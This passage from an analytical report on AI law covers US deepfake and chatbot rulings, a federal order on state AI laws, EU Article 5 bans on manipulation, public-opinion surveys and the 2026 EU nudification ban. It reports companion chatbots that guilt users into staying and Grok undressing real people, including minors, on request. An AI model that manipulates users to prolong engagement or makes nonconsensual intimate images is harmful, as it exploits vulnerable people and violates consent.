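Mendez thought a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He listed less restrictive means, including fact-checking by social media users and existing law on privacy, copyright and defamation. The existing-law argument thus became part of a constitutional ruling. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (2025), which supported California in the case, conceded that AB 2839 was broader than laws against impersonating officials.

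California's expert had warned that deepfakes spread too fast for officials to correct them. Events in New Hampshire support the warning. Before the state's primary in January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged phone calls in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged people from voting. By the time the federal communications regulator fined Kramer $6 million that September, anyone the calls had kept from voting had lost the chance to vote in the primary. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

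AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, a commentary from a conservative think tank, describes a tension between the state's interest in honest elections and the especially strong protection of political speech. The ruling leaves room for a narrower law. Mendez suggested that California could restrict false statements about when, where or how to vote, or false speech that actually interferes with voters. Such a law might cover a call like Kramer's but not Kohls's video.

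The second law, AB 2655, would have required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez rejected it on a different ground. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) holds that the law conflicts with Section 230, a federal statute that mostly shields websites from liability for what their users post. The order permanently bars California from enforcing AB 2655 against Elon Musk's X Corp. and the video site Rumble. Mendez did not decide the companies' free-speech claims.

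California appealed in September 2025. The challengers' brief of March 2026 defends the Section 230 ruling and argues that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment. Two civil liberties groups, FIRE and TechFreedom, supported the challengers in *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). Whatever happens on appeal, other courts do not have to follow Mendez's ruling because he is a trial judge.

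### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

Kohls used AI to make a joke of his own and chose to publish it, whereas nobody chooses or even reads a chatbot's reply before the user sees it. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered such replies in a suit against Character Technologies over the death of a 14-year-old boy, who had killed himself after long conversations with one of the company's chatbots. Conway let most of the case go ahead and said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her decision.

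In the same month as Conway's ruling, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact, that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, and that he could not recover damages. Walters was an unusually weak claimant because the journalist never published the story. Still, opponents of new rules who rely on defamation law instead should not assume that it will easily fit chatbots.

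Toymakers could also cite a 2011 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. California can answer that its toy ban applies whatever the toy talks about, whereas the video-game law targeted violent content. New York's law on chatbot features may be more exposed, because it forbids chatbots from telling children particular things, such as that the chatbot has emotions. A careful list of forbidden statements restricts less than a ban on the whole product but may be harder to defend in an American court.

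Courts may be more willing to accept rules that only require disclosure. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused xAI's request to block a California law on disclosing training data. California has asked the appeals court to uphold that refusal.

### Executive Order 14365

Opponents of state AI laws have also tried to override them at the federal level. A proposal to temporarily bar states from regulating AI had recently failed in Congress when President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*). In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and complained that 50 different sets of state rules make compliance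 harder, particularly for start-ups. He also objected that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers.

A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump relied mainly on pressure. The order directed:

- the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy;
- the commerce secretary to identify onerous state laws, and to deny the states concerned some federal broadband money as far as the law allows;
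- federal agencies to consider withholding other grants unless states agree not to enforce such laws;
- the communications and consumer protection regulators to examine whether federal rules could override some state laws;
- the president's advisers to draft legislation that would override conflicting state laws.

In drafting legislation, the advisers may not propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most rules about data centres, or a state's own use of AI. The order's exemption for child safety does not extend to the lawsuits or the funding conditions, and Futurism warned that state laws protecting children were therefore at risk. The America First Policy Institute's *An America First Federal AI Framework*, which supports the order, calls for a federal law that distinguishes child safety from "ideological mandates" like Colorado's. Futurism is right about the wording,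 though an administration that promises to protect children would find it awkward to sue a state over a law on talking toys.

The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. In May, Colorado replaced the law that Trump had criticised, but it was already under pressure to do so, and the order may not have made much difference. California and New York passed their toy bans and chatbot laws in the autumn. Those laws protect children, an area the order partly exempted, which suggests that the order left state legislators most confident there, although child safety would probably have been popular anyway.

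The complaint about 50 sets of rules is an argument for one national standard, whether strict or lenient. Trump also argued that some states regulate business beyond their borders. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in court in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all the pigs lived in other states.

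## Criteria for calling a use unacceptable

Supporters and opponents of restrictions mostly argue from the same few criteria, such as how severe a harm is and whether anyone can undo it. Article 7 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to weigh eleven factors before adding a use to the Act's high-risk list. These include how intense the harm could be, how many people it could reach, whether they can opt out, and how much good the system might do. The Act has no equivalent list of factors for prohibited practices, which legislators chose case by case.

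Eight criteria cover most of the arguments about AI:

| Criterion | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly could the use hurt one person? | A toy that tells a child where to find matches |
| Reversibility | Could anyone undo the harm? | A pupil can appeal against a wrong mark but cannot get back a year without learning to write |
| Scale | How many people would the same fault affect? | One biased marking program in a thousand schools |
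| Consent | Did the people affected agree, and could they have refused? | Nudification |
| Vulnerability | Are they less able than most to protect themselves? | A four-year-old with a talking bear |
| Performance | Does the system do what its seller says? | A border lie detector |
| Substitutes | Could people get the same benefit more safely? | An ordinary teddy bear |
| Accountability | Can somebody justly answer for mistakes? | An autonomous weapon |

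People who would ban some uses however well the system performs rely mainly on accountability. Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons rests on it, so the argument still applies if the weapons become more accurate. They can also appeal to consent, since a nudified picture wrongs the woman in it even if the man who made it never shares it.

Supporters of precaution consider how severe and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the users are. They also consider substitutes, since a family that can buy another toy loses little by waiting. Supporters of conditional permission care most about how well the product performs and how widely it is used, because a program that marks essays for a thousand schools repeats its mistakes in all of them. Opponents of restriction put an adult's consent first. They also consider substitutes, but they ask what the user will do without the product, since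 a patient who cannot get a therapist may have nobody else to talk to.

### When the criteria disagree

The people most vulnerable to harm from an AI tool often have the fewest alternatives to it. A bad therapy chatbot is more likely to harm a severely depressed man than someone who is mildly unhappy, but he may also be less able to find or afford a therapist. A ban protects him from the chatbot's mistakes but may take away his only help. The chatbot should be compared with what he would do without it, which could be ringing a crisis line or doing nothing, rather than with a good therapist.

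Consent and vulnerability also conflict, as in the dispute over Illinois's therapy law. A depressed man may very much want to use a therapy chatbot, and his illness is a good reason to overrule him only while it seriously impairs his judgement.

Good performance can count for or against a use. A lie detector is unacceptable if it cannot detect lies. Companion chatbots, however, worry people partly because they may become harder to leave as they get better at imitating a friend. A regulator therefore has to ask whether a system benefits the person using it as well as the company selling it.

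Severity and scale can also lead to different priorities. Suppose one app ruins the lives of 20 people, while another makes ten million people lose an hour of sleep a week, or more than 1,100 years of sleep in total. Someone who adds up all the harm might restrict the second app first, while someone who looks at the worst harm to any one person would start with the first. EU law on manipulation mostly focuses on harm to individuals, so it would probably not cover the second app.

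Article 7 allows the Commission to weigh factors against each other, so a large benefit can outweigh a moderate risk. Each ban in Article 5, by contrast, sets several conditions, and a company breaks it only if all of them hold. That makes the bans more predictable, but a use that is terrible in most respects can fall outside a ban because it fails one condition.

### The EU's bans on manipulation and exploitation

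Article 5(1)(a), the ban on manipulation, has five conditions:

1. A company puts an AI system on the market or into service, or somebody uses one.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
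4. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability arising from a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. The system must also materially distort behaviour, in aim or effect, and significant harm must again follow or be reasonably likely. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* describes the two bans as complementary, one dealing with covert influence and the other with people who are easy to exploit.

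The requirement of significant harm excludes most cases from prohibition. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission counts physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. To decide whether harm is significant, it considers how severe the harm is, whether small effects add up, how many people suffer it and how intensely, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be reversed. It sets no threshold in euros or days of illness.

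In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking, and some of them feel stressed and unwell as they quit. The Commission doesn't regard this as significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit to their health outweighs it. By contrast, CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* lists a chatbot that impersonates a user's friend among the examples of manipulation.

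### A companion chatbot that asks its user to stay

Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School reported in 2025 that popular companion apps responded to roughly two in five goodbyes by trying to delay the user, for example by making them feel guilty. In their experiments, such replies increased people's activity in the app after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, and curiosity and anger explained the increase better than enjoyment did.

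In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old widower in Lyon talks to a companion app every evening. When he types that he is going to bed, the chatbot replies that it will be lonely without him, and he stays for another hour.

The first condition is met because a company sells the app in the EU. The reply arguably meets the second too, since it makes a doubtful claim about the chatbot's feelings to pressure him. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Commission also accepts that dark patterns, meaning designs that trick or pressure users, can count as manipulative when significant harm is likely. *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), by the American campaign group Public Citizen, goes further and calls the design of AI companions "inherently deceptive". If that is right, every AI companion meets the second condition.

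The company can answer that it tells the widower he is talking to software. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, the legal scholar Joshua Krook (2025) doubts that this disclosure protects the widower much. He compares a chatbot to a magic show, whose audience knows the trick is not real and falls for it anyway. He also cites Meta-funded research in which people trusted an application more when a label told them it used AI.

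The company's records might settle whether the chatbot changed the widower's decision. If the company tested the app with and without the pleading reply, it knows how many extra minutes the reply adds on average. It is harder to show that the reply appreciably impaired his ability to make an informed decision, because he knew what time it was and when he had to get up.

A bereaved man who loses an hour to a companion app one evening has not suffered significant harm, but a year of such evenings might amount to it if he loses sleep, then friends, and becomes depressed. Krook notes that the EU AI Act's preamble accepts harm that accumulates over time, and the European Commission gives a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent as an example of possible psychological harm. But lonely people are more likely to download a companion app, so a regulator would have to separate the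 app's effects on him from those of his bereavement.

Krook examines this problem through the death of a Belgian man who killed himself in 2023 after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow blames the chatbot. Krook thinks a case under Article 5 could fail, because the man was already in despair and the company had nothing to gain from his death. In support of such a case, Krook cites an English coroner's finding that a stream of recommended posts about self-harm had contributed to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, although no single post would have been enough. The guidelines may make causation somewhat easier to establish than Krook suggests. Privacy World reports that the Commission asks for a plausible or reasonably likely causal link, which is less than proof that the chatbot alone was responsible.

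The ban on exploitation probably does not protect the widower. He is not old enough for his age to be an obvious vulnerability, and the European Commission says that loneliness does not count as a specific social or economic situation, because anybody can experience it. Exploiting loneliness can fall only under the ban on manipulation. A 13-year-old who received the same message would have a better case, since her age counts as a vulnerability and nobody would need to show that the technique was manipulative.

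Leaving out loneliness is odd in the case of companion apps, whose makers advertise to lonely people. The Commission's reason is understandable, since almost every advertiser appeals to some common human weakness. But companion apps create a more specific risk, because the company learns from the conversations how lonely each customer is. Legislators could address that risk without defining loneliness by prohibiting pleading replies, much as New York's law on chatbot features does for children.

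For now the widower's complaint would go to a national authority. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says these authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since August 2025, but calls the system highly fragmented. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report from the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes tests of several apps. Replika had strong safeguards against harmful content but encouraged dependency, while Character AI allowed deception and sexual content. The report concludes that existing enforcement is poorly suited to psychological harm. This is plausible, because a filter can block an explicit message, but dependency develops over many messages that each look harmless.

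### Persuasion without falsehood

Some critics think the ban on manipulation misses the kind of influence that chatbots are best at. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that a model can steer people with error-free answers by flattering them, leaving out the other side or choosing what to mention first. In their example, a ChatGPT user talking about sushi received a working link to a paid nutrition programme. An OpenAI engineer attributed such cases to hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. But the programme existed, so an accuracy check would have found no error.

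Li and colleagues are right that the ban will usually not cover such output, but accuracy is not the main reason. Article 5 prohibits manipulative techniques as well as deceptive ones, and a true statement can be manipulative, as when a chatbot truthfully tells the widower that none of his friends called this week. The sushi link falls outside the ban because buying a diet plan does not do significant harm. Li and colleagues also read the ban as requiring intent, although its wording covers effects as well as objectives.

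The criticism is stronger for changes in belief. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies when somebody takes a harmful decision, but a chatbot that always agreed with a user could make her more confident in a mistaken view for months without leading to any particular decision. If she then voted differently, her vote would be hard to describe as physical, psychological, financial or economic harm. A model that gave accurate but one-sided answers could slightly shift the opinions of millions of voters, probably without breaking the ban.

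Removing the harm condition would close this gap, but it would also cover much ordinary persuasion, such as a doctor frightening a patient into taking pills or a charity choosing the saddest photograph. A law could target something narrower, such as undisclosed payment for a recommendation. That would cover the sushi link if somebody had paid for it, without anyone having to decide how one-sided an answer may be.

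### What Americans find unacceptable

Legislators often defend bans by saying that the public finds a use unacceptable, and several researchers have studied why people react that way. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, surveyed 589 American adults about 100 applications. Each person saw 12 applications, ticked any of five qualities that applied to each (risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, and reducing accountability), and then rated its acceptability from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The table gives the average rating for seven applications and the percentage of people who ticked each quality.

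| Application | Rating | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Less accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to launch nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94 | 8 | 38 | 62 | 64 |
| Setting criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91 | 20 | 39 | 50 | 62 |
| Romance with an AI that has no robot body | 2.11 | 46 | 23 | 19 | 91 | 14 |
| Serving as someone's main psychologist | 3.14 | 81 | 35 | 4 | 42 | 31 |
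| Grading student work without human review | 3.23 | 52 | 44 | 33 | 25 | 67 |
| Predicting and preventing crimes | 4.00 | 63 | 56 | 21 | 38 | 27 |
| Emotional support in a personal crisis | 4.25 | 37 | 62 | 4 | 58 | 20 |

The researchers then tested whether the five qualities could predict the average ratings. They fitted a statistical model to 99 applications, used it to predict the rating of the remaining one, and repeated this for all 100. The model accounted for 91.4% of the variation between applications. A model using only risk and benefit accounted for 69.6%, so people seem to care about more than these two qualities.

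The 91.4% figure probably overstates how well the model predicts. Someone who dislikes an application may tick every bad quality without thinking about each one. An unpopular application would then look riskier simply because more of its raters disliked it, and the model would partly be using their dislike to predict that same dislike.

To remove this effect, Eriksson and colleagues split each application's raters into those who found it acceptable and those who did not. They averaged each group's views of the application and weighted the two averages equally, regardless of group size. With this method, the five qualities predicted 46.6% of the variation, which is still a lot but just short of the 50% they had set in advance as the threshold for success in their main test. The method may also be too strict. Only about 70 people rated each application, and so few of them can have accepted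 AI control of nuclear weapons that their average view is unreliable. The real figure could well lie between the two estimates.

People on both sides largely agreed about which applications were riskier (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement) but hardly agreed about which were beneficial (0.20). This makes it harder to settle disputes over bans by weighing risks against benefits, because opponents of a use may not see the benefit at all.

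None of the eight criteria covers unnaturalness, but it lowered ratings of both personal and organisational uses, whereas reduced accountability had a clear effect only on ratings of organisational uses. People who find something unnatural may have a good argument that they cannot easily put into words, such as that friendship needs another person. They may also just find it unfamiliar. In the 1970s many people thought it unnatural to conceive a baby in a laboratory, and most changed their minds once healthy children had been born.

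### Would better performance change their minds?

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a 2025 study by Simon Friis and James Riley, in which 2,357 American adults rated a selection from 940 occupations. The public supported automation in 30% of occupations when participants considered AI as it was. When they then imagined an AI that did the job better than a person and at lower cost, the share rose to 58%.

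Most of the resistance that Friis and Riley measured was therefore about performance. But for a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, people still rejected replacement by an AI that was better and cheaper. Those jobs fit the argument that some goods depend on another person's attention. Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports 23,570 ratings in total, only about 25 per occupation, so the exact list deserves less confidence than the overall pattern.

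Committed opponents look less flexible when researchers study them separately. Most participants in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* did not oppose the four AI applications it asked about, but most of those who did said they would not change their view even if AI proved beneficial. This is compatible with the results on jobs, since most people can be open to changing their minds even if a minority is not. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a summary of the research, which also covered 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

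The same researchers found that a single general attitude to AI best explained people's views of art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. If so, a person's objection to a legal chatbot may reflect their attitude to AI in general more than anything specific to legal chatbots. Eriksson and colleagues found larger differences between uses, perhaps because they asked about many more of them, from thanking an assistant to bombing a city. But differences between applications still accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings.

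Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people whether developers should build AI for ten uses, five jobs and five personal health tools. The average scores imply that about 83% favoured an AI IT support specialist and 38% an AI elementary school teacher. People who weighed consequences, such as time saved, were more likely to accept a use than people who appealed to a rule, such as that children need human teachers.

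Thinking in rules may make people reject AI, or people who already dislike an idea, such as an AI teacher, may find a rule the easiest way to explain their objection. Mun and colleagues also asked all participants what would change their minds, and nearly all named something, most often how well the system worked. The questionnaire more or less required an answer, so this does not prove that they would have changed their minds, but it does suggest that an apparently absolute rule can be only a strong presumption.

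Researchers cannot distinguish a presumption against a use from an absolute rule by asking only whether the use is wrong. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of opinion on military AI in nine countries, measures principled opposition by asking whether people agree, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who agree might or might not still object if an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians. To find out, researchers have to vary the number of deaths in the question, much as Friis and Riley varied performance.

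### Should public rejection count?

The best reason to count public rejection of a use is that people know things about their own lives that a regulator doesn't. If patients say they want a human listener, replacing the therapist with AI takes away something they value, whatever happens to their symptoms. Voters in a democracy may also forbid things for reasons experts find unconvincing, as long as they respect other people's rights.

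However, Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting of it (a correlation of 0.22), and that people who had tried a particular personal use were usually more accepting of that use. A ban based on public rejection could therefore sustain itself, because nobody would get the experience that might change their mind.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The survey was conducted only once, and people who approve of a use are more likely to try it. In the study by Mun and colleagues, frequent users of generative AI were more accepting, but people who knew more about AI ethics were less accepting, so learning about AI need not make people like it. Acceptance may also be a symptom of harm. If the widower in Lyon defends his companion app after a year of late nights, it could be helping him or he could have become dependent on it.

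Public disapproval is also a poor guide to what the law should prohibit. On average, Americans were neutral about using AI to predict crimes, yet the EU bans such predictions when they rest on profiling or personality traits alone. Americans strongly disapproved of romance with an AI, which is legal for adults. They rated emotional support in a crisis much more favorably than reliance on an AI psychologist, although the same chatbot could provide both.

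The weight given to an objection should depend partly on who is objecting. A defendant who does not want a machine to sentence him is refusing something that will happen to him, so his objection is about consent and deserves a lot of weight. Someone who finds a neighbour's AI girlfriend repulsive has a much weaker objection. Parents fall in between because they object on behalf of children too young to consent, though they disagree with one another about AI in schools as much as anyone does.

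Governments can often respect an objection without a ban by guaranteeing a human alternative. A hospital could let patients choose between a therapist and a chatbot, and a pupil could ask for a teacher to mark her essay. The alternative has to be available reasonably soon, since a patient who must wait eight months for a therapist has little choice. A guarantee cannot work when one decision applies to everybody. No citizen can opt out of an automated nuclear launch, so the public's overwhelming rejection of it is a legitimate reason for a ban, and governments should not wait to see whether experience changes people's minds.

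## How the wording of a ban decides edge cases

Legislators who want to ban a use have to describe it, and no description settles every case. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example in 1958 of a rule forbidding vehicles in a park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but people can reasonably disagree about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. General words have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. Hart later called this open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. A longer definition can settle some doubtful cases, but it uses more general words, which have doubtful cases of their own.

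Hart argued that drafters cannot eliminate the fringe of unclear cases because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in situations they never imagined. A council that bans vehicles to keep a park quiet has probably not thought about a child's electric car. Whoever rules on the car has to weigh the quiet against the child's fun, and the dictionary definition of "vehicle" does not settle which matters more.

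The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied in the same year that even the core is less settled than Hart thought. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, yet few would think the council meant to keep it out. If Fuller was right, a judge needs to know the purpose of a rule even when its words look clear. EU legislators try to state a law's purpose in its preamble, which is not binding by itself but guides the courts.

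A clear rule can still fit its purpose badly. Suppose a school forbids pupils to use chatbots for homework because it wants them to learn to write. The rule is over-inclusive because it stops a pupil from having a chatbot test her on French verbs, which does her writing no harm. It is under-inclusive because it lets a pupil generate his essay with a word processor's AI feature that isn't a chatbot. The school could instead tell pupils not to use AI in ways that undermine their learning. That fits both cases better, but pupils would have to guess which uses their teachers think undermine learning, and two teachers might disagree.

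### When a rule costs less than a standard

The ban on chatbots is a rule, and the instruction not to undermine learning is a standard. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the American economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by when officials work out what the law requires. They set a speed limit before anyone drives, but they decide what counts as "excessive" speed afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, while standards take more work to use, because people need advice to predict how a court will apply them and the court has to work out the answer in each case.

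A detailed rule tends to cost less overall than a vague one when the same situation comes up often. Suppose a detailed rule on filters for image generators costs €2 million more to write than a requirement for "adequate" filters, but saves each company €5,000 in legal advice. Ignoring court costs, the detailed rule is cheaper overall if more than 400 companies have to comply. If the technology changed so fast that officials had to rewrite the rule twice before most companies had used it, at another €2 million each time, the threshold would rise to 1,200.

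Kaplow also disputed the common assumption that rules are always cruder than standards. Rules cover too much when they are too simple, but a rule can contain as many exceptions as a court would recognise if somebody works them out. A court in a hurry, meanwhile, may apply a standard crudely. Legislators therefore have to decide both how much detail to include and who should supply it. The EU's ban on nudification (using AI to make a realistic intimate image of an identifiable person without consent) combines a precise list of body parts with a very open standard for safeguards.

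### How the Grok images led to an EU ban

Around the start of 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs to undress the people in them on request. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), users were able to generate thousands of nude images, including images of minors. X blocked such edits of real people after an international outcry.

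None of the eight practices then listed in Article 5 of the AI Act clearly covered AI nudification apps. Legislators added a ban through the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 mainly to simplify the Act. Michael McNamara, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the Omnibus, said "we are stopping it at source", whereas victims had too often been left to seek a remedy after discovering an image (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

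### What the ban covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two points to Article 5(1), and both have applied since 2 December 2026. Point (ba) concerns realistic images, video, audio or similar material that depicts an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity. The person must have explicitly consented to that particular use of AI. For example, a woman who posed nude for a photographer has not agreed to let anyone use AI to turn the photograph into a video.

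Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material. It has no exception for consent, and it applies even if the child is not real. National law may still allow some activities, such as police investigations and tests of whether a system complies with the ban.

On their own, these two points could condemn almost any capable image model, because determined users can get such pictures out of most of them. Article 5(1a) therefore narrows the ban. A provider may not sell a system or put it into service if either of these is true:

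- making the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose;
- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A deployer breaks the ban only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material. Someone who generates a nude by accident, or who uses a badly protected image generator to draw a cat, does not break it, even if the company that sells the generator is breaking the law.

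Private users are not deployers, so the ban does not seem to cover a 15-year-old boy who nudifies a classmate for his own amusement, although it does cover the company that supplied the app. Alexandersson (2026) says in a Swedish commentary, *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, that private individuals are covered, but this is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of a deployer. National criminal law may still apply to the boy, and an EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing certain sexual deepfakes.

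The list of intimate parts also leaves out much of what upset people about Grok, since many of the images showed women in bikinis or underwear. The preamble lists the genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. Realistic partial nudity is outside the ban if none of these is visible and there is no sexually explicit activity. A tool can therefore remain legal even if a man uses it to make a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini and posts it in the office group chat, which may humiliate her badly.

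The line is drawn there so that clothes shops can offer software that shows customers how they would look in a garment. The preamble gives these try-on applications as an example of a lawful use. A ban on "degrading" images would have covered the office picture, but a swimwear shop would then have had to guess which of its customers' pictures a court might find degrading.

### A dedicated app

An app that advertises undressing anyone in a photograph is the easiest case, because undressing people is its intended purpose and its users don't have the consent of the people pictured.

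An app that makes nude images of consenting adults can be legal, for example if performers use it to make pictures of themselves. According to the preamble, such an app should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A tick box for the uploader would presumably not be enough, since a malicious uploader would tick it too.

If the maker of the undressing app renamed it a swimwear designer and deleted the advertisements, the ban would probably still cover it. Customers could foreseeably and repeatedly use the app to undress people, and it would still lack safeguards.

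The highest possible fine for such an app may be much lower than the €35 million in most news reports. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An app with yearly sales of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000. Clear wording also does not guarantee enforcement. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began.

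### A general image model with filters

A general image generator has legitimate purposes, so whether a ban covers it depends on how easily users can misuse it and how good its safeguards are. Grok as it worked before X's changes would be a fairly easy case for nude pictures, because anyone could get one by typing a sentence.

A harder case is a generator that refuses plain requests but complies when prompted with an unusual phrase. If the phrase works once in ten thousand attempts, the outcome is hardly reproducible. But if someone posts a phrase on a forum and it works most of the time, the outcome is reproducible, and the company must fix the fault once it finds out.

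The law sets no figure for how often filters may fail. Suppose users of one generator try 10,000 times a day to undress somebody in an image, and its filters stop 99% of these attempts. The generator still makes 100 prohibited images a day, or more than 36,000 a year. Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome, and a regulator could argue that these do not. But the company could cite the preamble, which accepts state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the outcome, and point out that its competitors' filters stop only 97%.

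This part of the ban is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and there is a good case for using one here because a list of approved filters written in 2026 would soon be out of date, whereas the state of the art changes as filters improve. The preamble lists several kinds of measure, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse, but does not require a company to use any particular one. This flexibility also matters because strict filters can block legitimate work. A generator that refuses every request involving nudity is less useful to art students and medical illustrators, whose work the ban mostly does not cover.

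The European Commission is trying to make the standard more predictable. It published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect, and anyone can comment on them until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Like a rule, guidelines can answer some questions before a company ends up in court, but companies had to design their safeguards for the first deadline without them.

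Even the final guidelines may not settle the matter. The European Commission says of its 2025 guidelines on Article 5, which the new ones will complement, that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the law. A company could follow the Commission's advice on filters and the court could later disagree with that advice, although a regulator would find it awkward to fine the company for following it.

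### An open-weight model that somebody else alters

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so responsibility may move from the original developer to the person who modifies it. Suppose a developer releases an image model with sensible safeguards. A man trains it further on nude photographs and builds a website where visitors can upload pictures of women they know. He is now the provider of a new system whose purpose is nudification, so the ban applies to him. The AI Act's exemption for open-source software does not protect him because, as Alexandersson notes, it does not cover prohibited practices.

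The man might skip the website and publish only a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes what a model produces. It is unclear whether that breaks the ban, because Article 5 prohibits AI systems, and a file that does nothing until someone loads it into other software may not be one. Alexandersson would hold a person responsible for making a LoRA designed to undress people, but doubts that the ban covers distributing model weights in the same way. That distinction is hard to maintain because a LoRA consists of weights. The better argument for covering the file is that it has no other use, whereas the original model has many.

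Whether the original developer is responsible depends on the words "significant technical modification". Retraining a model on thousands of photographs surely qualifies, so the developer would not be responsible for the man's website. Deleting the one line of code that switches on a filter probably does not qualify, so a developer who relied on such a filter could be held responsible.

Loading somebody else's LoRA falls between these cases. It can greatly change what the model produces, yet may take the user only a couple of clicks. The developer is probably safe if courts look at the change in the model, but may have to anticipate whatever strangers publish if courts look at the user's effort. Under the preamble, which corrections are reasonable depends on how the developer released the system, and this gives developers some allowance. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix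 it quickly, but nobody can recall copies people have downloaded.

### Edits that add no exposure

Article 5(1b) excludes edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of any sexual activity already shown. The preamble's examples include changing the background, adding a heading and adjusting the brightness. A photographer can therefore use AI to brighten a nude portrait without asking for the sitter's consent again.

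Small differences in the picture can change whether the ban applies. If the original is pixelated over the intimate parts and the software fills them in, exposure increases and the ban can apply. Replacing a bedroom background with the woman's office leaves exposure unchanged, so that edit is allowed, even though her colleagues might believe the picture and she might lose her job over it.

Face-swapping is the most awkward case. Suppose a man puts an actress's face on a pornographic video whose performers all agreed to appear in it. The bodies are no more exposed than before and the activity is unchanged, so a very literal reader could apply the exclusion to this typical sexual deepfake. A court would almost certainly reject that reading, because the man has generated a sexual video of someone who was not in the original. But the court would have to rely on the ban's purpose as well as its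 words, as Fuller thought courts must.

### Texas bans an intention and Britain a tool

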